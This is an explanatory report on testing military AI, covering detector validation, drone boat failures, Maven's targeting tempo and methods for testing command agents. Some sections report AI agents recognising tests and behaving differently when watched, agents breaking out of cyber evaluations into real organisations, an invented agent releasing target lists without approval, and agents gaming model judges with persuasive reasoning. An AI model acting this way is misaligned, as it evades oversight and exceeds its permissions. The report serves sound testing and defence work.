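DoD requires verification, validation and then accreditation before testers rely on a simulation. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the simulation for a particular use, so a simulator accredited for training crews to read the screen may be unsuitable for estimating recall in woodland.

To validate a simulation of the detector, the team should first write down how closely simulated recall must match real recall, for example within five percentage points in each kind of terrain. It should then record the simulator's predictions for a set of flights, make the flights, and compare the results. The predictions should be recorded first because a developer who has seen the flight results can adjust the simulated haze or shadows until the simulator matches them, which would show only that it can reproduce those flights.

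Simulated and real results must also be compared separately for each type of terrain, because errors can cancel out in the average. Suppose the simulator predicts that the detector will find 90 of 100 vehicles in the open and 90 of 100 in woodland, but in the real flights the detector finds 98 and 82. Both totals are 180 out of 200, even though the simulator is wrong by eight percentage points in each terrain. A unit that fights mainly in woodland would be misled about how many vehicles the detector will find.

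A live test may find no difference from the simulation only because it is too small to detect one. If the team flies over only 20 vehicles and the detector finds 18, the 95% interval for real recall runs from about 68% to 99%, so simulators that predicted 75% and 95% would both pass. Measuring a recall near 90% to within five points takes about 140 independent vehicles, so validating the simulation can require much of the flying it was supposed to save. DOT&E, the operational test director's office, says that digital models must be coupled with live data that validates and updates them.

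The team also needs to check whether crews behave the same way in a simulator as in the field. In a simulator, they know that nobody will die if they accept a false mark, and they are seldom cold or short of sleep. The team can compare the share of false marks that the same crews accept in each setting. If they accept 20% in the simulator and 45% in the field, the simulator may still be useful for measuring delays but not for measuring judgement.

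### Drone boats that would not work together

In 2025 the US Navy had several failures with autonomous boats that combined hulls and software from different companies. When it tried to launch 30 of them in May, more than a dozen running Lattice, command software from the company Anduril, did not follow their instructions and automatically idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Part of the Journal's account is reproduced in *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a post on Law in Action, a blog hostile to Anduril. The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews were towing them to shore until 9 the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but a follow-up report by Navy personnel complained that company representatives had misguided the military.

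In a published reply, Anduril conceded that "we do fail … a lot" but called the reported failures a tiny fraction of thousands of tests. It said that the stories lacked context and suggested that competitors had supplied them. It also described failures as an unavoidable part of development, as DroneXL (2025) reported. Some failures are unavoidable, but the fraction of all tests that fail is a poor measure of risk, because it counts a bench test of one component the same as a launch of 30 boats. A buyer would learn more from the number of multi-boat trials, the failures in those trials, and the results of repeating them after repairs.

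Two accidents followed that summer, off California and elsewhere. In one, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. In the other, that July, a drone boat stalled, and while officials worked on a software fault, another drone boat struck its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. The two drone boats were made by rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software.

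Afterwards the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The pause does not show that L3Harris's software caused either accident. Without a published investigation, the explanation comes largely from one source.

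The July collision still illustrates a fault that tests of a single boat would miss. Stopping is often a sensible fallback for one boat in open water, but it creates an obstacle for the boats behind. Whether it is safe depends on how quickly those boats detect or receive word of the stop and how their software responds. Testers could have one boat stop at random moments while others follow at different distances, first in simulation, then with the real radios on a bench, and only then at sea.

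### The US manual and its counterparts

DoD Manual 5000.101 sets out procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems. Test agencies use it to judge whether a system accomplishes its mission (effectiveness), whether units can use and support it in service (suitability), whether it withstands attack (survivability) and, for weapons, how well it destroys its targets (lethality). The Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, still included the manual in July 2026, with no recorded changes.

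The manual covers less than its title suggests. DoD concentrated on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excluded reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore suits the detector, but it does not cover the language models on GenAI.mil or a drone trained with rewards to fly in simulation.

For systems within its scope, the manual makes several demands that a team testing the detector would notice:

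- The test set that operational testers keep from the developer must contain unfamiliar examples as well as typical ones, so that the test covers changed conditions.
- The programme manager must give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. Testers help to write these rights into the contract, because a supplier may refuse them later.
- Testers must evaluate the model inside the system, including any loss of performance when engineers compress it for another computer.
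- Live-fire testing must include attacks on the AI itself, such as poisoned data and inputs designed to evade detection.
- Test teams must record which versions of hardware and software they used in each simulation.

DoD leaves the criteria for an adequate test to the test agencies, so one agency might demand 300 encounters with vehicles and another 50. The director of operational testing (DOT&E) approves exceptions for programmes on the department's oversight list, but this check depends on an office with fewer staff than before the 2025 cuts. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* calls for sustained investment in test facilities that can imitate enemy systems using AI and other new technologies. Without them, a range trial may have to rely on an opposing force that behaves much less cleverly than a real enemy.

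CDAO's operational-test framework is guidance on testing an AI-enabled capability as it performs representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries. All four of the office's test frameworks were still on its website in late July 2026. A team using them together could trace a late warning to the model, the connection between components, or the crew.

The UK Ministry of Defence is changing how it tests all military equipment. In *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated on 30 January 2026, the ministry says it wants evidence that helps people understand and improve a system as well as assure it. According to DSEI, Andrew Caldwell, a senior testing official, argued at its London arms fair that current methods cannot meet future needs. He wanted virtual tests, and tests that can deploy with forces, to supplement those on fixed ranges.

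The plan for providing these services was less advanced. In a notice to industry early in 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence said it was still developing its strategy for future test services and estimated that the resulting contract would start in April 2033. A British programme fielding a detector before then will have to rely largely on existing arrangements. The ministry's similarly named *MOD Evaluation Strategy to 2030*, published in July 2026, is about whether projects and policies achieve their aims and provide value for money.

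### Comparing the crew, the machine and the team

A test of the detector with its operators needs to measure how well the crew alone, the detector alone, and the two together perform. For example, all three could be tested on the same 100 armoured and 1,000 civilian vehicles.

| | Armoured vehicles found | Civilian vehicles wrongly reported | Typical time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew alone | 75 | 12 | 40 seconds |
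| Detector alone | 90 | 10 | 4 seconds |
| Crew with detector | 83 | 3 | 15 seconds |

The team does better than the crew alone on every measure. Compared with the detector alone, it finds seven fewer armoured vehicles but makes seven fewer wrong reports. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mission, and wrong reports matter more if someone might fire because of them.

The totals don't show how the crew used the boxes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, produces two kinds of error. A crew may accept a box that is wrong, or stop searching places where no box appears. To measure the second kind, testers can examine the results for just the ten armoured vehicles that the detector missed. Suppose crews working alone found six of these, but crews with the detector found only two. The detector would have made crews worse at finding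 the vehicles that only they could catch. If they had searched as carefully as the crews working alone, the team would have found 87 vehicles instead of 83.

DoD's manual requires testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. It also calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. Eye-tracking, for instance, could show whether a crew looked at the video before accepting a box. A questionnaire about trust can't show this, because a crew may report scepticism and still press "accept" every time.

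Crews improve with practice, so half should start with the detector and half without it, then switch. Otherwise a tester may credit the detector with an improvement that came from a second day on the same ground. The test also needs enough runs. If crews give timely warnings in 12 of 20 runs without the detector and 16 of 20 with it, the measured gain is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 48. The team needs about 80 independent runs with the detector and 80 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 80%. Eighty runs by four crews would count as fewer than 80 independent runs, because a careless crew is likely to be careless repeatedly.

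A short test may also understate automation bias. On the first day a crew will probably check every box, but after 200 correct ones it may barely look at the next. Testers can insert a few false boxes late in a long exercise and count how many the crew accepts. These have to be rare enough that the crew doesn't start expecting them. The mix of vehicles also affects how much crews trust the system. If half the vehicles in an exercise are armoured, nearly every box will be right, and crews will learn to trust the system more than is safe on a busy civilian road.

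The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends that, during development, testers check whether users' trust matches the system's reliability, to avoid costly rework. At that stage, engineers can still change the screen or the confidence threshold. By the formal operational test, the quickest remedy may be another hour of training and a warning in the manual, which would not fix the cause.

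### What haste does to the review

In the rear area described earlier, where one vehicle in 200 is armoured, the detector marks 289 vehicles as armoured, 90 correctly and 199 wrongly. The value of the operators' review depends mainly on how many of those 199 mistakes they catch.

| Review | Right marks accepted | Wrong marks accepted | Share of accepted marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, every mark accepted | 90 | 199 | 31% |
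| Operators reject 80% of wrong marks and 10% of right ones | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| In haste, they reject 30% of wrong marks and 10% of right ones | 81 | 139 | 37% |

The hurried review improves the share of correct marks by only six percentage points over no review, and the operators wrongly reject nine real armoured vehicles. Because they reject about 69 marks, they still appear to be in control, and an official who counted rejections as proof of human judgement would miss both problems. To reveal them, the test needs to record what each vehicle really was.

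Operators can rush because the system's design gives them too little time. If a careful check takes 20 seconds, checking 289 marks takes about 96 minutes. A crew with an hour has about 12 seconds for each mark, even if it never pauses. Telling the operators to be more careful won't give them more time. The programme could add a second operator, raise the detector's threshold or restrict its use to areas with fewer civilian vehicles, and should then measure the rejection rates again.

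### Maven's tempo in the Iran campaign

The same arithmetic applies on a larger scale to the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes how image models mark possible targets with yellow boxes on a user's screen. The user can then compare available aircraft and weapons, order a strike and watch the result in the same software. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before.

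If people reviewed all 1,000 targets during those 24 hours, one reviewer working without a break would have had 86 seconds for each, and more reviewers would have had proportionately longer. The table also gives the time at 400 targets a day, the midpoint of the 300 to 500 that CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports for the later campaign.

| Reviewers at work at any moment | Minutes per target at 1,000 a day | Minutes per target at 400 a day |
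|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 18 |
| 20 | 29 | 72 |
| 50 | 72 | 180 |

Keeping 20 reviewers at work around the clock on 12-hour shifts takes 40 people. If two people must examine every target separately, each reviewer has half as long per target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. But the smaller cell did more than review targets, and the exercises are not evidence of how many people reviewed targets in 2026.

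These figures would mislead if most of the review took place before the war, which is likely for the first day's strikes. CSIS notes that US forces were then relying on long-standing targeting work by Central Command, which directs US operations in the region. Staff could have spent weeks in 2025 examining a fixed air-defence site that forces struck in the first hour. High opening rates have also occurred elsewhere. Israel's military announced 1,600 Hezbollah targets struck in 24 hours in September 2024, according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. The later rate of 300 to 500 a day may reveal more about review under pressure, because prepared lists run down and staff have to find and check mobile targets quickly.

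Defenders of Maven argue that it saves time on gathering data and leaves more for judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff had once spent about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, a task that took 100 minutes could be done in 10 and still include 3 minutes of analysis. The argument fails at higher speeds. In an opinion piece, Rudaw (2026) relays a claim that language models raised Maven's capacity to 5,000 targets a day, from fewer than 100 before AI. With the same staff, a fiftyfold increase would leave 2 minutes for the whole task, less than the 3 once spent on analysis alone.

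CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, because people can validate the AI's labels. But the fact that people can validate labels doesn't show how carefully they did it, and the exercise comparison covers output per person, not mistakes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The public record does not appear to establish how many people reviewed targets, how long they spent on each, or how many of the system's suggestions they rejected. It also does not appear to separate the targets that Maven proposed from those that people had already listed and only managed in the software. These gaps matter for the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day, which killed more than 170 people, mostly students. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War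 on Iran* cites a New York Times report that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor describes the building as formerly part of a military complex. If a reviewer had only an outdated record of the site, with no recent image or other source to compare it with, half an hour would have helped no more than 86 seconds.

DoD could answer several of these questions if Maven's logs record when each reviewer opened a target, what the screen showed and what the reviewer decided. Investigators could then compare rejection rates at quiet and busy times, and check a random sample of accepted targets against later evidence. If reviewers rejected 15% of suggestions at 100 targets a day but only 3% at 1,000, and the suggestions were of similar quality, the difference would be strong evidence that the faster pace had weakened the review.

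## Testing agents for command and control

Agent Network would have software do more of the work that people now do with Maven before ordering a strike. DoD launched the project on 25 June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, but will not select or strike targets on their own. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the underlying software. The first uses are decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

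DoD promised rigorous testing at the launch but gave no test plan, measures or results, and none appear to have become public since. The measures it has described mostly concern speed. In the January strategy that created the project, the Department of War (2026) required a first demonstration with users within six months and monthly reports on how fast each flagship project was deploying. It also ordered measures of usage and mission impact but did not define them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

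None of this shows that DoD tests the agents badly, since it may have a thorough plan that is classified. But a defence intelligence official from outside the programme told Defense One that tracking how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

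### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods could support a promise like DoD's. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices, such as a metric or a required procedure. They then identified what these practices assume about the system under test, keeping an assumption only if a method's description stated or directly implied it. They used a dozen interviews with specialists, chosen through personal contacts, to help interpret the findings.

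The study is a structured review that identified eight assumptions behind documented methods. It did not run any agents, so it cannot show how often an agent would fail in service after passing a test based on those methods. Classified work and the informal skill of people who run test ranges may already fill some of the gaps.

| What established tests assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
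| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents devise new actions as they pursue a goal |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems are known before fielding | The set of tools, databases and helper agents can grow later |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, and memory carries over between runs |
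| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory and tools can alter behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as circumstances change |
| Results for a component remain a guide after integration | Agents send each other free text and interpret it as they run |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents adapt and delegate, often faster than a person can follow |

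Richard and colleagues illustrate the assumptions with invented command scenarios. In one, an agent recommends how to reassign units across a theatre of war. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and, an hour before the main attack, moving the unit that screens it. Testers normally save effort by testing one example from each class of behaviour. Both proposals belong to the class of unit reassignments, so a tester who sampled the maintenance move might never see the one that leaves the attacking force exposed. Finer classes would catch this case, but the agent can combine units, times and tasks in more ways than anyone can list.

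Another agent maintains a shared picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group. It chooses which radars, aircraft and allied reports to consult, so if testers add fog, they may also change which sources it uses. If the picture then gets worse, they can't easily tell whether the fog or the change of sources was responsible. The agent also carries its memory from one watch to the next, so it may no longer behave as it did when it passed the test, even though the software version is the same. That memory includes inferences from earlier observations, and the officer coming on duty can't tell the inferences from the observations.

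Testers have to judge changes of priority made by an agent that coordinates several levels of command. If the agent moves fuel from one brigade to another overnight, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. The order to the fuel convoy would look the same in both cases.

A planning agent might delegate supplies, strikes and reconnaissance to three helper agents. Each could return a sound plan, but the supply plan might have the force moving on Monday and the strike plan might have it moving on Tuesday. Testing each helper alone can't reveal this conflict, which arises only when the planning agent combines the plans.

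Tests of the whole assembly, though the obvious answer, may not be sensitive enough. Richard and colleagues cite research finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. They also cite a security experiment in which two models each complied with an attacker less than 3% of the time, but the attack succeeded 43% of the time when the attacker combined them. The 43% figure comes from a deliberate attack and doesn't carry over to a command system, but the experiment is good evidence that safe components can make an unsafe whole.

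### Ten claims that testers might still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim that an agent system is safe to field. They propose ten narrower claims, each of which depends on methods still in development.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy in one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared operating envelope, as in automated driving | Battlefields are harder to describe in advance than roads, and an enemy changes them |
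| Testers can recognise an unsafe plan behind an acceptable answer | Step-by-step review of recorded runs | Labelling the steps is slow and costly |
| A checker compares high-consequence actions with rules before they take effect | Run-time rules of the kind described earlier | Many mission goals are too vague to write as rules |
| Testers can separate a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Many runs from the same starting state | A steady average can hide local instability |
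| They can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replayed runs and deliberate edits to the agent's memory | Logs show what the agent used, not which item caused the change |
| An authorised correction reaches everything that depends on the corrected fact, in time | Tests that correct a fact and search for surviving copies | Harm can build up before every copy changes |
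| Evidence about single agents is re-established for the assembled team | Tests that vary how the agents are connected, and red-teaming of the whole | No agreed procedure for such red-teaming is public |
| Testers can observe and characterise the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Free text has no specification to test against |
| They can trace a failure to its origin and measure how errors spread | Planted faults at each handover | Checks at handovers miss well-formed messages with wrong content |
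| They can detect behaviour that appears only in the assembly | Monitoring of tool use and coordination | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

None of the ten covers whether an operator can supervise the agents. Testing this requires experiments with people, like those described for the detector's crews, and a measured baseline of the agents' behaviour to compare with the participants' trust.

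Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them under command-and-control conditions, so the table is more useful for planning tests than for approving a system. For example, a programme that could support only the rule-checking claim might let an agent draft target lists but block it from sending them.

### Grading the steps as well as the answer

Suppose the agent that ranks the detector's boxes produces a correct target list in 90 of 100 exercise runs. A review of the recorded steps shows that in 8 of those 90 runs the agent relied on a day-old report that happened to still be right. In another 4 it sent the list to the weapons cell without waiting for an officer's approval, so only 78 runs were acceptable. The old reports would have produced wrong lists if the vehicles had moved, and the unapproved lists did no harm only because it was an exercise.

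An agent can also reach a correct answer despite choosing a poor tool, using a wrong setting, taking steps in the wrong order or causing an irreversible side effect. Several research benchmarks now score these errors directly, including TRAJECT-Bench and AgentProcessBench, which Richard and colleagues consider promising.

Step-by-step grading can also go wrong, because an agent can reach a good result by several routes and a tester who compares every run with one ideal route will fail some valid runs. It is better to write conditions that any acceptable route must meet, such as that approval comes before release and that every report is less than an hour old. Software can check these conditions in the log even if the agent words its messages differently each time. It is much harder to write a condition for whether the agent gave enough weight to a conflicting report, so a person still has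 to read that part of the run.

### Models as judges

Reviewing 100 runs of 20 steps each means judging 2,000 steps, so evaluators may want to give the work to another model. Richard and colleagues summarise mixed evidence on how reliable these judges are. On software tasks, judges that could gather their own evidence were nearly as reliable as human graders. But in the first benchmark of such judges with expert labels, none did well on every type of task. In another study, judges changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the grading instructions without changing their meaning. When researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions the same, the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90%.

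These errors can distort a comparison between two agents. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good runs but also 30% of bad ones. An agent that succeeds in 80% of runs will score 82%, and one that succeeds in 60% will score 69%, so the measured gap is 13 percentage points instead of 20. Suppose also that the worse agent writes more persuasive reasoning, which raises the share of its bad runs that pass from 30% to 57%, a relative increase of 90%. Its score then rises to 80%, two points below the better agent's.

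Testers can measure the judge's errors by having officers grade a random sample of the same runs. They can then correct the score:

true success rate = (score − share of bad runs passed) / (share of good runs passed − share of bad runs passed)

For the score of 69%, this gives (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 60%, the correct figure. The same correction would wrongly turn the persuasive agent's 80% into 77%, because its bad runs no longer pass at the 30% rate the formula assumes. The officers therefore need to grade a sample of runs from each agent, and a new sample after any update that changes how an agent explains itself. Richard and colleagues think model judges are better suited to exploring and sorting runs than to certifying a system.

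### Why 99% per step is not enough

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of completing a 20-step task without an error. To have a 99% chance of completing the whole task, it would need a 99.95% chance of getting each step right.

An agent's steps usually aren't independent, because each starts from the output of the one before and a single cause, such as a misleading report, can spoil several. Agents that average 99% per step can therefore get quite different results on the whole task.

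| How the errors fall, with 99% of all steps correct | Runs with no error |
|---|---|
| Never more than one error in a run | 80% |
| Independently | 82% |
| Mostly in a few confusing missions | 93% |
| All in the same runs, which fail at every step | 99% |

The 93% figure is for a case in which 1 mission in 20 is confusing, and the agent gets 99.9% of steps right on ordinary missions but only 82% on confusing ones. This agent looks better overall than one with independent errors, but it makes at least one error on about 98% of the confusing missions. If an enemy's deception causes the confusion, those missions may matter most. Testers should therefore report results by type of mission.

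Difficult calculations could also cause errors to cluster. Defense One reports that Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argues that language models can perform only a limited number of operations for each fragment of text, so they will fail at sufficiently complex tasks. An agent can avoid this limit by passing a calculation to ordinary software, but testers would have to check that it does so when it should.

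The 99% figure may also be wrong for the full task, because testers who examine each step separately usually supply clean inputs, whereas the later steps of a real run begin with a long and untidy record. If accuracy fell to 97% for the last ten steps, only about 67% of runs would be free of errors. If accuracy stayed at 99% but the agent noticed and repaired half of its errors, about 90% of runs would succeed.

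It is safer to measure complete runs and to repeat them from the same starting state. Counting steps, like counting video frames, can make a test look larger than it is. Fifty runs of 20 steps contain 1,000 steps, but if the correlation between steps in the same run is 0.2, they provide only as much evidence as about 208 independent steps.

### Agents that recognise a test or get out of it

These methods also assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in service. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. The best model distinguished tests from real use with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and models did better on records of agents at work than on chats. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it,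 though it won't necessarily do so.

If an agent follows its rules more carefully when it recognises a test, 299 clean runs on an obviously artificial range will show only how it behaves on such ranges, and more runs there won't solve the problem. Testers can check for this difference by giving the agent the same task in an artificial setting and in one that closely copies real work. If it waits for approval in 98 of 100 artificial runs but only 81 of 100 realistic ones, the realistic figure is the better guide to how it will behave in service.

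Agents have also escaped their tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, which implies that they had recognised it as a test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had breached real organisations during cyber evaluations. Agents that had not been told to attack anything have also broken into Australian government computers, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026).

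Military test ranges therefore need separate evidence that nothing the agent does can reach a live system. Before the agent runs, a separate team should try to get out of the range by every route available to the agent, including shared passwords, software updates and forgotten connections. The range also needs logs that the agent cannot alter. For some agents, even defining the boundary of the range will be hard. Help Net Security reports that the US Army has asked companies for offensive cyber agents that can copy themselves onto nearby devices and work with minimal human oversight, though it isn't known whether a working version exists.

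Isolating a test range makes it safer but less realistic, so an agent can more easily recognise it as a test. Replayed traffic and copies of real databases can make the range more realistic without connecting it to outside networks, but some difference will remain because a simulated headquarters doesn't answer questions as a real one would.

US Army Cyber Command deploys its AI agents in stages. Its task force trains them for jobs such as data engineering, has them operate in a sandbox and then lets them work on the Army's part of DoD's network, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. People check the agents' work every day, and the command gives agents more freedom as they demonstrate what they can do, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

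Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October 2026 that none of the agents had yet strayed, and he credited tight limits. Published accounts of his remarks don't include the number of tasks or attempts. A clean record under tight limits is also weak evidence of how the agents would behave under looser ones, so whenever the limits are loosened, the newly permitted actions need new tests.

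### Testing whether an agent understands its orders

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a test for agents that take orders in ordinary language. Operators write typical orders and record in advance what they mean by each. A red team then creates misleading circumstances, and testers compare the agent's interpretation with the recorded meaning.

For example, an operator might write "Report armour approaching the bridge" and record that this means the railway bridge, from either bank, out to five kilometres. The red team then plants a false report of heavy traffic at a road bridge upstream. If the agent watches the road bridge instead, the red team has changed the effect of a genuine order without altering the order. A test that checks only the agent's final report could miss this, because every vehicle the agent listed might really be there.

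Sahoo combines the results into a score:

interpretation score = 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning

The distance is 0 if the two meanings match and 1 if they have nothing in common. The agency buying the system sets the pass mark.

The average can hide dangerous errors. An agent that interprets 95 orders perfectly and 5 completely wrongly scores 0.95, the same as one that is slightly wrong on all 100. If one of the 5 was an order to cease fire, the two agents are not equally safe. A buyer could set a separate pass mark for orders whose misreading might kill people. The test also requires judging how far apart two interpretations are, and if a model does this, the scores are subject to the weaknesses of model judges.

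So far, Sahoo has illustrated the method only with an invented mission and invented scores, not measurements of a real agent. In the mission, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. An adversary plants false sensor data, and three drones accept it. The interpretation score falls only from 0.95 to 0.91, far above the alert level of 0.7, so it would not have warned the commander on its own. The warning comes from a separate measure of how far the agents' beliefs differ from the operator's.

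When the commander then tells the drones to disregard the false target, one acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo would test for this separately, by dividing the change in behaviour that a correction produces by the change the operator intended. To be certified, an agent would need a ratio of at least 0.9 on large corrections. During missions, the system would also issue small, harmless corrections that the agent could not distinguish from routine orders. If that worked, commanders would have some evidence of whether agents obey outside the test range, where they have less reason to expect a test.

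## What a procurement audit establishes and what it leaves to testing

Companies supply most of the systems described so far, including the software behind Agent Network, so a defence organisation also has to account for how it bought them. In a procurement audit, examiners check whether officials followed the rules for a purchase, received what the contract promised and kept proper records. An audit can expose an unfair bidding process or an invoice for work that nobody did, but it can show how well a detector finds tanks in woodland only if a tester has already measured that.

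### How auditors reach a finding

Several bodies audit procurement. In the United States, the Defense Contract Audit Agency checks contractors' prices and costs, for example by comparing invoices with timesheets. DoD's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) is part of the department but also reports to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is outside the department and works for Congress. In the United Kingdom, the National Audit Office reports to Parliament on whether departments spend money economically, efficiently and effectively, but may not question the merits of a policy.

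Auditors first choose their criteria, the rules or promises they will judge the purchase against. They then collect records, interview officials and compare what happened with what should have happened. Under US government auditing standards, a full finding consists of the criteria, the condition, the cause and the effect. Suppose the detector's contract calls for three test reports and the auditors find only two. The requirement for three reports is the criterion, and the missing report is the condition. The cause might be that the responsible officer moved to another post, and the effect might be that the government paid $80,000 for work it cannot show it received.

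DoD OIG's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covers a real programme similar to the invented detector. Maven began in 2017 as an effort to automate the analysis of full-motion video. The review is formally an evaluation, but it followed much the same steps as an audit. The evaluators examined four contracts and one cooperative agreement with universities, taking their criteria from federal and defence acquisition regulations, DoD policy and the contracts themselves. Such contracts usually come with a work statement that sets measurable standards and a surveillance plan that describes how the government will check them.

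The auditors found that officials had monitored the work properly but had never formally documented their methods, which could cause lapses when staff changed. The Maven team then produced a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide, and DoD OIG closed its recommendation on documentation. A second recommendation, that acquisition officials consider adopting Maven's methods more widely, was still open when the report was published. DoD OIG labels such a recommendation "resolved" because officials have agreed to it, even though it remains open.

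Auditors can rarely examine every contract, so readers also need to know how the sample was chosen. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary of a DoD OIG report, officials had improperly awarded 11 of the 14 IT service contracts reviewed. The sample was nonstatistical, so the result is evidence about those 14 contracts and a reason to examine others, but it can't be used to estimate the share of all such contracts with this problem. Even if the 14 had been drawn at random, the 95% interval for that share would have been wide, from about 49% to 95%.

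### Audit, testing, security authorisation and legal review

A military system may go through three kinds of review besides an audit. The table compares them in general terms, and practice varies between countries and programmes.

| | Procurement audit | Technical testing | Security authorisation | Legal review of weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did officials buy it properly and get what they paid for? | Does it work well enough in its intended use? | Is the security risk of running it on this network, for this mission, acceptable? | Would international law prohibit its use in some or all circumstances? |
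| Evidence | Contracts, invoices, acceptance forms, interviews and existing test reports | Measurements from recorded data, range trials and exercises | Design documents, code scans, access controls and sometimes trial attacks | The weapon's design, its intended use and test results |
| Timing | Usually after the contract award, sometimes years later | From early development until after fielding | Before the system goes onto the network, with later renewals | Before fielding, and again after major changes |
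| Independence | High for GAO and the National Audit Office, lower for auditors inside a ministry | Low for a supplier's own tests, higher for a separate test agency | An official inside the defence organisation decides | Lawyers inside the defence organisation decide |
| Power to stop fielding | None, since auditors report and recommend | Usually indirect, because another official weighs the results | Yes, by refusing authorisation | Yes, if the rules require a completed review first |
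| Typical blind spot | Poor performance that the contract never measured | Conditions and enemy methods that nobody included | Wrong answers from secure software | Field performance that differs from the test figures |

The official who grants an authority to operate (ATO) has the clearest power to stop a system. Every software system needs an ATO before it can run on DoD's network (DefenseScoop, 2023). Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, explains that assessors consider people, processes and technology together for one mission. An ATO for replaying the detector's video in a training school would therefore not cover using the detector for warnings in combat, even with identical software.

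Carroll criticises the process as slow and static. Assessors rarely understand the newest commercial software, the threats to it, the mission and the compliance rules all at once, and Carroll argues that this produces "compliance theater" instead of security. Delay can also be dangerous. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that repairs for known operational faults had waited for authorisation, and believed that software had caused civilian deaths. DoD is piloting AI agents to do some of the compliance work, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. That could shorten the wait, but it won't make assessors better at judging an unfamiliar model.

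States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, including the United Kingdom, must review new weapons to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but DoD policy requires its own legal reviews. Among other things, lawyers consider whether a force can direct the weapon at a specific military objective, and they need test results to judge this. In the rear area described earlier, more than two-thirds of the detector's marks were wrong even though it met both its limits. A lawyer who saw only those limits could badly misjudge a weapon that fired at every mark. The detector might never receive a legal review while it is on an unarmed drone, because these reviews concern weapons.

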